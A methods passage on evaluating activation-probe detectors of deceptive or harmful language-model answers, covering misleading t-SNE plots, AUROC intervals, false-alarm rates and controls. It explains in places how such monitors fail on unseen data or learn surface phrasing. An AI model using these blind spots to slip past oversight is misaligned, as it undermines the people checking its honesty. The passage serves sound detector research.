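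One study calls data clusterable if high affinities are much more common within clusters than between them. Sorting the table of affinities by cluster should then produce dense blocks along the diagonal. All five data sets passed this test. But after 10,000 steps, ten times the default, three of the t-SNE maps looked like a single diamond full of tiny groups, one like a ball and one like a tangle of hair.

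Yang and colleagues then tried to improve the maps of the three smallest data sets. Changing the perplexity to values from 10 to 150 didn't help, and neither did using a lighter-tailed distribution for similarities in the map. Two other optimisation methods often reached a lower loss, which means a better fit by t-SNE's own standard, but the clusters remained hidden. A different method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, showed the clusters clearly, yet its maps had a higher t-SNE loss in all three cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that the problem is the loss itself, because minimising it more effectively leads away from the map a reader would want.

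This is strong evidence that clusters can be missing from a well-optimised map, but it may overstate the risk for a typical detector paper. Four of the five data sets have more than 100,000 points, the size at which Kobak and Berens found that standard maps lose their white space. A plot of 2,000 answers is less likely to have this problem. For large data sets, Kobak and Berens recommended keeping some exaggeration until the end of the optimisation, which is not among the repairs that Yang and colleagues describe.

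They also checked the conditions of the theorems about visible clusters and found violations in every data set they tested, including the handwritten digits that Linderman and Steinerberger had used as an example. At perplexity 30, 46% of the pairs of images within a digit class had less affinity than the theorem requires. A violation means that the theorem offers no guarantee, but it evidently doesn't predict a bad map, since t-SNE displays the digits well.

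The study reports no classifier accuracy. But if high affinities mostly connect points in the same cluster, then a point's near neighbours mostly share its cluster, and by the purity argument a nearest-neighbour vote should recover the clusters well. Even the simplest distance-based detector would probably succeed in these cases, although the map shows nothing useful.

### Why the expected clusters are missing

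When a t-SNE plot shows no clusters, the cause may be the activations, the perplexity or the final layout. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) offer a way to distinguish these causes by examining the affinities before the algorithm places any points. If the affinities don't reflect the classes, no layout based on them will. If they do and the plot still doesn't show the classes, the layout is the problem.

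They treat the affinities as links between points, drop the weakest, and compute two numbers for each point. Precision is the share of the point's total link strength that goes to points with its own label, so it measures neighbourhood purity, with closer neighbours counting more. Recall measures how well the point is connected to the rest of its class. In the more lenient version, recall is 1 if links within the class connect the point, directly or indirectly, to every other member.

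In a data set of 19,029 nerve fibres in the brain, no single t-SNE perplexity suited all eight classes. At the usual value of 30, t-SNE broke classes into several islands. A search for the perplexity with the best balance of precision and recall gave 606, but one class was still split at that value and needed 1,331. At still higher values, other classes began to merge.

van der Hoorn and colleagues also found a fault in the layout. UMAP, run twice with the same settings on the fibres, once drew a class in two pieces with another class between them and once drew it whole. Its recall was high, so the split came from the layout and not from the data.

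In a third example, the labels were the problem. Recordings of human movement had six labels but formed only about three groups, one consisting of a single activity and two of several activities mixed together. Precision was low for the mixed activities. Of the three results, only this one should worry somebody building a detector, and mainly if the detector is based on distances. Low recall with high precision only means that a class forms several islands, and a nearest-neighbour detector can still recognise each of them. Like Yang and colleagues, van der Hoorn and colleagues give no classifier accuracies with these examples, so they don't show whether a linear probe could have separated the mixed activities.

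If the perplexity is chosen using these numbers, the plot depends partly on the labels, because the numbers are calculated from them. Van der Hoorn and colleagues tune perplexity to the labels for the fibres but advise against doing so for the movement data, because it could impose a structure that the data lack. A detector paper that tunes its plot this way should report this and also show the plot at the default setting.

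### Why separation tells more than its absence

There is a logical reason why the studies agree. One working detector is enough to show that activations can support detection, and where neighbourhoods are label-pure, a nearest-neighbour classifier is such a detector, but showing that they can't would require ruling out every detector. A mixed plot is evidence, at most, against detectors that rely on ordinary distances at one neighbourhood size. The activations may still contain a signal in a low-variance direction or a boundary that only a linear probe would find, and the plot may look mixed because of a poor choice of perplexity or a distorted layout.

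A mixed plot is still weak evidence that a problem is hard. In the 2017 study, the maps of Madelon with all its features, Melanoma, and Corel with ten features were mixed, and the best classifiers also did poorly on them. Parasites was the only exception among the real datasets. It is reasonable for a researcher to examine the layer with the clearest plot first, but not to abandon the other layers because of their plots.

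Published t-SNE plots warrant more caution than plots a researcher makes firsthand. Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect that negative results with t-SNE often go unreported, partly because visual separation is hard to quantify. If researchers publish only the plots that show the classes separating, readers can't tell how many layers, settings or data sets gave worse plots.

Even a trustworthy separation gives only a rough lower limit on a detector's discriminative power. Suppose a plot shows 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive answers in two clean groups, except for 20 honest answers among the deceptive ones. Most readers would call this separation perfect, and its purity of about 0.98 guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.96. But a nearest-neighbour detector would flag those 20 honest answers, a false positive rate of 2%. In a system where deception is rare, most of the detector's alarms could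 be false.

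## What people see in the plots and how they use them

Rauber and colleagues measured visual separation with a formula, but most readers of a detector paper judge it by eye. The researchers who drew the plot also chose its method, settings and layer, often while looking at the coloured result. Both the reader's judgement and these choices affect how much the plot reveals about the activations.

### Which tasks people do well

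In *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed 60 participants, nearly all graduate students, plots of eight data sets made with twelve methods. The dots were grey, except any that a question referred to, and participants answered by drawing a lasso around a group of dots.

One of the methods was UMAP, from 2018. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, gives each link a strength between 0 and 1, and arranges the points on the page so that the link strengths there resemble those in the data. The number of neighbours works much like perplexity in t-SNE. Like t-SNE, UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than large distances.

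The table shows precision, the share of the selected points that belonged to the correct class.

| Task | Highest precision | For comparison | Average of all twelve methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select each cluster | UMAP, 89% | t-SNE, 85% | 69% |
| Select the cluster that contains a marked point | UMAP, 86% | t-SNE, 85% | 67% |
| Select the cluster nearest to a marked cluster | UMAP, 44% | PCA, 39% | 32% |
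| Select the densest cluster | t-SNLE (a linear variant of t-SNE), 41% | PCA, 34% | 29% |

People were good at finding groups in t-SNE and UMAP plots, even without colours. They were poor at judging distance and density with every method, which is consistent with t-SNE distorting both.

The conditions favoured the plots, however. Xia and colleagues chose data sets whose classes separated visibly with at least one method. Twenty other people, who knew the number and size of the classes, had picked the best of five perplexities for each data set. They chose a perplexity of 5 for three data sets, 15 for two and 40 for three, so no single setting suited them all. Since every data set contained real classes, the study can't show how often people see clusters in data that have no real classes.

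Participants also ranked the twelve plots of each data set by how well the clusters separated. UMAP averaged 9.3 points out of 12, t-SNE 8.6 and PCA 5.9. The rankings had a correlation of about 0.75 with accuracy at finding clusters, so when a data set has real classes, people tend to prefer the plots that show them.

People are much worse at noticing when a plot is wrong. In *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts*, Heulot, Fekete and Aupetit (2017) asked 24 data analysts whether two highlighted groups of dots belonged to the same cluster. In the hard cases, the plot had split a real cluster or put two different ones together, and the analysts could hardly ever detect this from the plot alone. They did much better with an interactive version that coloured the dots by their distance in the original data from the dot under the cursor. They felt about equally confident with both versions,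 and their confidence had little to do with whether they were right. The plots were made with two methods other than t-SNE, but t-SNE can also split clusters, and a printed figure lacks this interactive colouring.

### Judging the separation of two colours

Detector plots show the classes in colour, so the reader only has to judge how well the colours separate. Sedlmair, Tatu and colleagues (2012), in *A Taxonomy of Visual Cluster Separation Factors*, tested whether a formula could replace this judgement. They reduced 75 data sets with four methods, including t-SNE, and computed two scores for each plot. The centroid measure is based on the share of points that lie closer to the centre of their own class than to any other centre. The grid measure is based on how mixed the classes are in each cell of a grid laid over the plot. Two of the researchers then inspected over 800 plots and judged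 whether the scores were plausible.

The scores failed in more than half of the cases, and in more than two-thirds of those with real data. Some were high for plots in which the researchers saw poor separation, and others were low for plots with clearly distinct classes. In slides for a talk on the study, Sedlmair (2012) showed two plots with the same centroid score of 93 out of 100, one labelled good and the other bad. The centroid score can also be poor when the classes are visibly separate, for example if honest answers form a ring around a compact group of deceptive ones, because both classes then have the same centre.

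*SepMe*, a later study by Aupetit and Sedlmair, found a measure that matches human judgement better. It compared 2,002 measures, made by combining 17 ways of defining a point's neighbours with 14 ways of measuring how pure the neighbourhoods are, with different settings. The best predictor was neighbourhood purity on the plot, measured as the average proportion of neighbours from the same class. This is fairly good news for t-SNE plots, since people seem to respond largely to the property that t-SNE preserves best.

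But people also respond to other features of a plot. *Uncovering How Scatterplot Features Skew Visual Class Separation* (Bae, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2025) reports an online study with 150 participants and 294 two-colour scatterplots, the format of most detector plots. Participants saw two plots at a time and chose the one whose colours looked more separated. A model that combined 26 features of the plots, some of them describing the shape and density of each class, predicted these choices better than the best existing measure.

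Readers also disagree with one another. In the study by Bae and colleagues, all participants chose the same plot for one pair, but they split 8 to 7 for another. Bae and colleagues object that the two judges in the 2012 study may not represent people in general. *CLAMS* addresses the same variation in plots without colours and offers a measure that predicts how ambiguous the clusters will be. Readers may therefore disagree with a caption that describes two classes as "clearly separated". None of these studies of coloured plots tested whether the judgements were true of the original data.

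### How researchers choose a method

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews 136 papers from visual analytics, the field that builds interactive tools for exploring data. Of these, 75 used t-SNE, 31 used UMAP, and 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. The review sorts the uses into seven tasks and rates which methods suit each. It counts a use as misuse when the task depends on something the method doesn't preserve. By this standard, t-SNE had the most misuses, and UMAP had the highest proportion of misuses.

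Readers of a detector plot are judging class separability, one of the seven tasks. Jeon and colleagues split this task into judging how mixed the classes are and how far apart they are. In their assessment, t-SNE and UMAP show the mixing well but exaggerate the distance. They therefore recommend PCA or multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to reproduce the original distances in the plot.

The recommendation suits somebody who wants to judge distances, but it could mislead somebody building a detector. A PCA plot can represent the large distances fairly and still hide the difference the detector needs to pick up, as it might with Kumar's activations.

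The ratings are also coarse, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. They rate each method as a whole, ignoring perplexity, seed and other settings, partly because nearly all the papers they examined did not report them. This is a limitation for t-SNE because a higher perplexity or PCA initialization can improve the large-scale layout. A mismatch between method and task also does not prove that a paper's conclusions were wrong.

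The popularity of t-SNE and UMAP also depends on the field. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that papers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use PCA and similar linear methods much more often. It also reports that researchers use the plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data, in ways that may lead to biased interpretations. Neither review covers detector papers, so we can't assume their figures apply to those papers.

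Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who use such plots, half of them visual analytics researchers and half from other fields. Five said that colleagues had recommended t-SNE or UMAP, and two had asked ChatGPT for advice. Three used UMAP because they expected reviewers to object to a less familiar method. All eight specialists they interviewed agreed that misuse persists, which is unsurprising because the team had recruited them from people who had written papers about the problem. Five of the specialists blamed the convenient software for t-SNE and UMAP, which makes other methods seem like extra work. Two suspected that people are drawn to well-separated clusters.

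### Do t-SNE plots reveal outliers?

Jeon and colleagues rate t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding outliers, and cite Xia and colleagues as evidence that people find outliers better with these methods than with PCA. This seems to contradict the theorem of Bergam and colleagues, which limits how far any point can appear from the others on a finished t-SNE map.

The two results concern different kinds of points. In the second task in the table, participants selected the cluster that contained a marked point, a difficult one near the edge of its class. This was the closest task to finding outliers, which Xia and colleagues did not test. The theorem is about points far from all the others. A t-SNE plot can help people assign a borderline answer to the right group and still hide an extreme one among ordinary answers.

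Heulot and colleagues asked the analysts directly whether a highlighted dot was an outlier. On the difficult questions about outliers, the analysts were 30 to 38% more accurate with the interactive colouring than with the plot alone. But the plots came from MDS and a related method, so the result may not hold for t-SNE.

For extreme outliers, the theorem and its accompanying experiments are better evidence than the favourable rating, which shouldn't reassure anyone looking for a new kind of deception. Measuring each answer's distance to its nearest neighbours in activation space is a more direct test.

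### Hidden dots and small classes

A plot can also mislead even when every dot is in the right place. In *Choosing Visualization Techniques for Multidimensional Data Projection Tasks*, Etemadpour, Linsen and colleagues point out that dots which cover one another make patterns hard to find. The effect of this overplotting depends on how the researcher draws the dots. *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (2021) reports Quadri and Rosen's finding that the number, size and opacity of the dots all strongly affect which clusters people perceive.

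Drawing order also affects which colour dominates a two-colour plot. Many plotting scripts draw one class first and the other on top. Suppose 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive answers are spread at random over the same square of 150 by 150 pixels, as opaque dots 3 pixels in radius. If the deceptive answers are drawn last, their colour covers about 72% of the square, the honest colour shows on only 20%, and 8% is blank. A reader would see a mostly deceptive region, though the classes are equally common there. Drawing the dots in random order would give each colour about 46%.

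Drawing order can also hide a detector's likely errors. If 20 honest answers are drawn under the 1,000 deceptive ones in this square, on average only 28% of each honest dot remains visible. A nearest-neighbour detector would probably flag the honest answers as deceptive, yet the cluster would look almost entirely deceptive. Smaller or partly transparent dots reduce the problem, as do separate panels for each class with the same axes.

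Unequal class sizes mislead readers in a different way. With 5,000 honest and 50 deceptive answers, 99% of the dots have the honest colour. Even if the labels were random, neighbourhood purity would average about 0.98, because nearly every answer has honest neighbours. The lower limit on AUROC derived from purity doesn't apply here because it assumes equal classes. A large area of one colour shows only that honest answers are common, so the reader has to check whether the 50 deceptive dots are near one another. Those dots may be hidden under the honest ones if the researcher draws them first.

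Plotting equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers avoids this illusion, but it can make deception look far more common than it is in actual use. A few honest answers that land among the deceptive ones then look less serious than they are.

### Choosing the best-looking plot

Eight of the 12 practitioners that Jeon and colleagues interviewed had tuned the settings of t-SNE or UMAP by hand. They wanted plots that were easy to interpret or pleasing to look at, with well-separated classes or clusters. Four of them didn't know what the settings did.

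A researcher who tries five perplexities and three random seeds on each layer of a 32-layer model has 32 × 5 × 3 = 480 plots to choose from, and more with UMAP or different samples of answers. A reader who sees only one plot can't tell whether it is typical or the best of them.

Different layers have different activations, so one layer may really separate the classes better than another. Showing that layer is reasonable if the paper explains how the researcher chose it. Changing the perplexity affects which neighbours count but leaves the activations the same, and changing the seed affects only the layout.

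Even the random seed can greatly change the impression a plot gives. Suppose honest and deceptive answers on three topics form six clusters, which a random start arranges in a ring in random order. In 6 of the 20 possible arrangements of honest and deceptive clusters, or 30%, the three honest clusters are next to one another, and a straight line can separate them from the deceptive ones. If a researcher tries three seeds, the chance of getting at least one such map is 66%. If they also try five perplexities with each seed, the chance is over 99%, provided that the clusters remain intact and each run arranges them independently. A map chosen for this separation suggests that a single flat boundary could separate the classes in activation space, which may be false.

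Still, choosing the best plot is more likely to exaggerate a real difference than to create a false one. If the classes were thoroughly mixed in the activations, even the best of 480 plots would probably look mixed.

Kim, Telea and colleagues distinguish good visual separation from high visual separation in *Visual Cluster Separation Using High-Dimensional Sharpened Dimensionality Reduction* (2021). A plot has good separation when the clusters it shows match those in the data. Someone who tunes the settings until the colours look distinct is aiming for high separation, and will get it more often than the data warrant.

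A researcher can choose between seeds without looking at the colours by keeping the map with the lowest value of t-SNE's cost function. This doesn't work for choosing a perplexity, because each perplexity gives the algorithm different affinities to match. If the researcher chooses by the colours, the labels influence the plot, and it loses part of its main advantage over a probe's fit to its training data. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the layer and perplexity on half of the answers, then running t-SNE once on the other half and printing that map, whatever it looks like.

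## Measuring discriminative power and reporting it beside a plot

Using separate answers to choose settings and report results matters even more for a detector than for a plot, because a detector's AUROC is meant to estimate how well it will perform on new answers. The first step is to decide which new answers the estimate should cover.

### Split, choose, then score

A random split can put answers to the same question in both the training and test sets. That is harmless only if the detector will be used on the same questions. If it will be used on new questions, all answers to a question have to go in the same set. If it will be used on new topics or sources, whole topics or data sets have to be kept together in the same way.

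Sometimes the stricter split changes little. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in multi-step arithmetic and trained probes to detect them from activations. Their 1,400 examples came from only 500 problems, but keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the split changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. They also held out each of five error types from training in turn, and the AUROC on the held-out type stayed above 0.91.

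In other cases, accuracy falls sharply on new data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to recognise harmful requests. On a random 20% of the same data, accuracy was above 98%. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests the probes had not seen, they caught between 0 and 30.5%. Accuracy at a single threshold can fall sharply just because all the scores have shifted. But one probe flagged none of the HarmBench requests and about 10% of the harmless requests in another unseen collection, so any threshold low enough to catch a HarmBench request would also have flagged at least that share of the harmless ones.

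The next step is to choose the layer, the tokens and the penalty on large weights, using only the training part of the data. For example, *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) describes probes for insecure code and chooses all three settings by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the groups, scores the remaining fifth, and repeats until every fifth has been scored. The chosen probe scored the 152 held-out samples only after the settings were fixed.

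Choosing the layer by its test score can inflate the result considerably. For example, if 32 layers each had a true AUROC of 0.90 and their errors were independent, the best layer would score around 0.96 on average on a test set of 50 positive and 50 negative cases. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. Goel and colleagues report their main AUROCs from the same folds they used to choose the layer, but these values are above 0.98, so the inflation can hardly affect their conclusion.

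*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) fits and scores its classifiers by cross-validation within the test data, and describes the result as an upper bound on separability rather than the performance of a working monitor. That description is sensible for any AUROC from a detector trained on the kind of data it is tested on.

The last step is to score the held-out answers with everything fixed, including the threshold. Schwarz (2026) did this in *The Entanglement Wall* for harmful requests in five language models. For each model, Schwarz used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to set the probe's direction, and another 100 of each to choose the layer and the threshold. The threshold was low enough to catch about 95% of the harmful requests in that second set. On a further 320 harmful and 250 harmless requests, the AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999.

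Schwarz then applied the same probes to 70 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless on the same topic. The AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. The thresholds still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69 to 99% of the harmless ones. Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher than the harmless one 83 to 93% of the time, but the topic shifted both scores so much that no single threshold worked well for all pairs.

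### Putting an interval on the AUROC

Another test set of the same kind would give a slightly different AUROC. Hanley and McNeil's formula estimates the standard error from the AUROC, A, and the numbers of positive and negative cases, n₁ and n₀:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ is the probability that two random positive cases both outrank one random negative case, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive case outranks two random negative ones. If the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

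For an AUROC of 0.90 with 50 positive and 50 negative cases, Q₁ is 0.818, Q₂ is 0.853 and A² is 0.81. This gives

SE² = (0.09 + 49 × 0.0082 + 49 × 0.0426) / 2,500 = 0.00103

The standard error is 0.032, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) is about 0.84 to 0.96, which covers both a mediocre detector and a very good one. With 500 cases of each class, the standard error would be 0.010. Adding only negative cases helps much less, because the standard error is still 0.029 with 50 positive and 5,000 negative cases.

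Nicholls (2014), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*, compared this formula with DeLong's method, which uses every individual score and assumes no particular distribution. The two agreed closely on 40 real data sets from drug discovery, and differed most where there were only 8 or 16 positive cases. Researchers who have the scores can use DeLong's method, and readers who have only the AUROC and the class sizes can use the formula to work out a rough interval. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a medical study, uses the formula before data collection to check that 193 patients would be enough.

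A symmetric confidence interval for an AUROC, A, near 1 can extend above 1. *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, a review of medical prediction models, avoids this by computing the interval for log(A/(1 − A)) and converting its endpoints back. In the example above, the interval becomes 0.82 to 0.95. Kumar's probe reached an AUROC of 1 to three decimals. When the AUROC is exactly 1, its estimated standard error is zero, which is too optimistic. If a detector misses none of 200 deceptive answers at a threshold fixed beforehand, its true miss rate could still be about 1.5%.

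The formula also assumes independent cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that it can understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several lesions. Several answers to the same question raise the same problem. If 50 deceptive answers consisted of five near-identical answers to each of ten questions, and the honest answers did too, the standard error would be about 0.074 instead of 0.032.

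A bootstrap over whole questions gives an interval for the AUROC. It draws questions at random with replacement, recomputes the AUROC, and repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the middle 95% of the results. Schwarz likewise keeps both requests of a pair together when resampling. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) resamples single sentences, with 10,000 draws, and scores two methods on the same draws when comparing them.

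Scoring a probe and a baseline on the same cases gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their AUROCs, because their errors are correlated. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance of this difference as the sum of the two AUROCs' variances minus twice their covariance. If both AUROCs have a standard error of 0.032 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard error of 0.020, compared with 0.045 for separate test sets. A probe can therefore reliably beat a baseline even when their confidence intervals overlap.

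None of these intervals accounts for the choice of training data. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), a language model wrote five prompts for each of six test sets, and a second model generated training examples from each prompt. The gap in AUROC between the best and worst prompts ranged from 0.01 to 0.23, depending on the test set, while repeated samples from one prompt varied by only 0.004 to 0.016. The model that wrote the prompts had read the test files, so the best results are probably too high, but the spread still suggests that a detector's AUROC can depend heavily on how its training data was generated.

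Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found a similar problem in probes for whether a model senses that it is being tested. Noël built 36 probe directions from different wordings and scored four sizes of one model with them. With one wording, the score rose with model size (a correlation of 0.94), and with another it fell (−0.82). More test cases would only have narrowed the interval around each wording's result, so a comparison between models needs several wordings.

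### What a high AUROC can hide

A detector in use needs a threshold for flagging answers, and most of the answers it sees will be honest. If scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in each class, an AUROC of 0.95 puts the class means 2.33 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 1% of honest answers also lies 2.33 standard deviations above the honest mean. That places it at the deceptive mean, so the detector catches 50% of the deceptive answers.

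Now let 100 of 100,000 answers be deceptive. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are deceptive:

| False positive rate | True positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 85 | 9,990 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 999 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 22 | 100 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 8% | 8 | 10 | 45% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, about 20 of every 21 alarms are false. An AUROC of 0.99 would raise the number of true alarms from 50 to 83 but leave the 999 false ones. If an alarm sends an answer to a second, more careful check, 1,049 checks to catch 50 positives may be acceptable, but this many false alarms probably aren't acceptable if each one blocks a user.

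The AUROC doesn't determine the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, because ROC curves of different shapes can have the same area. With an AUROC of 0.95, the exponential curve behind Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a true positive rate of 78%, while normal scores give 50%. Real detectors can do much worse than either curve predicts. In *AgentDecept*, the AUROC of 0.979 would mean a true positive rate of about 71% if the scores were normal, but the actual figure was 18.9%. A paper that proposes a detector for use should therefore report the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate. *Beyond Liars' Bench* acknowledges that deployed lie detectors need strict limits on false positives, but leaves that analysis to later work because it studies what the activations represent, and AUROC is a reasonable choice for that purpose.

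Nicholls reasonably defends AUROC on statistical grounds, because it uses all the cases, while a rate at one strict threshold depends on a few. With 100 deceptive and 1,000 honest test answers, only ten honest answers lie above a 1% threshold. By Nicholls's formula, the 50% in the table would have an interval of roughly 37 to 63%, while the AUROC would be known to within 0.03. With 50 honest answers, nobody can measure a 1% rate. It is therefore best to report both measures and to collect many more honest answers, which are usually easy to collect.

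Calibration is separate from discriminative power. If a detector is calibrated, about 90% of the answers to which it gives a 0.9 probability of being deceptive are deceptive. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't detect bad calibration. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives an example from language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When asked whether the other model was flattering its user, one of them nearly always answered no, so its accuracy was 0.50. The relative strength of its "yes" and "no" still had an AUROC of 0.83, so a better threshold would have recovered much of the missing information.

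Calibration also depends on how common deception is. If a probe is calibrated on equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers but used where one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a stated probability of 90% corresponds to a true probability of 0.9%. The ranking of answers doesn't change, and researchers can correct the probabilities if they know the new base rate.

### Controls for the number

A high AUROC may come from a mistake in the procedure, the probe's capacity to memorise, or something other than the property of interest, and each of these needs its own control.

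To test for mistakes, a researcher can shuffle the labels at random and repeat the whole procedure. The held-out AUROC should then average 0.5. If the researcher had chosen the best of 32 layers on a test set with 50 cases per class, it would instead be about 0.62 (again treating the layers as independent), revealing the leak. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how high an AUROC can get by chance.

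Shuffled labels say little about memorising, because a memorised random label is useless on a new case. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a control in which memorising pays. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, every word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe that memorises words can succeed on new sentences. They call the difference between real accuracy and control accuracy selectivity:

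| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could have reached its accuracy largely by memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy on the real task than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

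*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unnatural because they fix one tag per word, which makes pure memorisation the best solution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control tasks ranked its own probe as the least selective, while its other tests ranked it as the most selective. Activations encode which word they belong to, so a probe's success on the control task is due partly to the activations. This objection matters less for a detector than for linguistics. If a probe can learn a random label for each question and reproduce it on other answers to that question, whole questions must be held out, whether the success comes from the probe or the activations.

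High selectivity also doesn't rule out a confounder, though the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it to mean that the activations encode the target property. For example, the probe that learned role-play instead of deception would have high selectivity, because it would score almost perfectly on the real labels and at chance on shuffled ones.

Shuffling labels within each source fixes this. The control probe can then still learn the source, so selectivity measures only what the real probe learns beyond that. In the role-play example, each source has only one label, so shuffling within a source changes nothing and selectivity correctly drops to zero. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for position. Its probes predict whether an activation copied from a chain of reasoning into another run will work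 there, and activations from early in the chain work more often. After shuffling within each position, the real probes' AUROC was still higher than the control's in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

Another control compares the probe's AUROC with the spread of AUROCs from random directions. Their average is uninformative because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1, so the average has to be about 0.5. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions stayed close to 0.5 at every layer of six models. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), on a small matched set, 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91. An AUROC of 0.85 from a probe trained on other data falls within that range, so it is not evidence that the probe does better than a random direction.

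A text-only classifier tested on the same split is probably both the most useful control for a detector and the easiest to run. Wang and colleagues used counts of single words and short word sequences and reached accuracies of 0.84 to 1.00 on harmful requests, mostly above 0.95, close to those of their probes. For flattery, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used TF-IDF, which came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe's AUROC for one model and within 0.03 to 0.08 for another. The paper infers that the activations hold at least a little information that the text does not. This inference is premature, because TF-IDF ignores word order and a stronger text classifier might have closed the gap.

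Finding out what a probe responds to requires changing the text. Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of requests but kept their form, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8 to 37% of these harmless requests correctly. When GPT-4o reworded them, accuracy returned to between 83 and 100%. The probes had evidently learned a good deal about how people phrase harmful requests.

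### Measuring the map

The quality of a t-SNE map needs its own measures. Trustworthiness asks whether an answer's neighbours on the map are also its neighbours in activation space. For n answers and k neighbours,

T = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k)

The inner sum runs over the answers j that are among the k nearest to i on the map but not in activation space, and r(i, j) is j's rank by distance from i in activation space. Continuity swaps the two spaces, so it penalises the map for separating answers that are neighbours in activation space. Both measures equal 1 when the map preserves every answer's set of k nearest neighbours.

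Trustworthiness can be high even when a map preserves none of the true nearest neighbours. With 2,000 answers and k = 30, randomly placed points score about 0.5, but a map would score 0.992 if every answer's 30 neighbours on it were its 31st to 60th nearest in activation space. Van der Hoorn and colleagues add that it is unclear whether k should match the perplexity, and that such scores are better for comparing maps than for judging a single map.

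A single score also doesn't show which parts of a map are inaccurate. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) compares each point's neighbours in the original space with its neighbours in the map, and shows how well the map preserves neighbourhoods of different sizes. In a detector plot, this could show that the map is less reliable at the border between the classes than at their centres.

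Trustworthiness and continuity are computed without the labels, so they can't show whether the map misrepresents the classes. Neighbourhood purity can, if the researcher computes it from both the activations and the map coordinates, using the same k. A purity of 0.95 in activation space and 0.70 on the map means that the classes are better separated in the activations than they appear on the map. A rise from 0.55 in activation space to 0.90 on the map would be suspicious, and the first thing to check is whether somebody tuned the map to the labels. If both values are close to what shuffled labels give, the mixed colours on the map reflect real mixing in the activations.

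Agreement between repeated maps is worth checking but proves less. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) added a little noise to tabular data and found that points' nearest neighbours after dimension reduction were rather unstable with most methods, including t-SNE. In one breast cancer dataset, the clusters found in the reduced data were moderately stable but unrelated to the true classes.

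The AUROC of a classifier fitted to the two map coordinates measures how well the classes separate on the map, not how well the detector separates them. It changes with the seed and perplexity, though the detector's scores do not. It is near 0.5 when the classes differ only in a low-variance direction, where a probe can be almost perfect. It also isn't a test on new answers, because t-SNE used the test activations to build the map. It is fine to report this AUROC as a summary of how well the colours separate in the plot, provided that the caption describes it that way.

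### Plots that show the scores

A histogram of held-out scores, with one colour per class and a line at the threshold, shows directly how well the detector separates the classes. The overlap shows the detector's error, and the share of honest answers above the threshold is the false positive rate. At an AUROC of 0.95 with normally distributed scores, the two humps are distinct, yet a threshold halfway between them misclassifies 12% of each class. Each class should be scaled to its own size, or 50 deceptive answers will be hard to see beside 5,000 honest ones. A logarithmic vertical axis makes the few high-scoring honest answers visible.

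Schwarz draws a compact version that shows the median, middle half and middle 80% of each class's scores next to the threshold, for both the original test data and the same-topic pairs. The figure shows that the harmless requests have moved across the threshold, but it leaves out the top tenth of scores, where all of a strict detector's false alarms would be.

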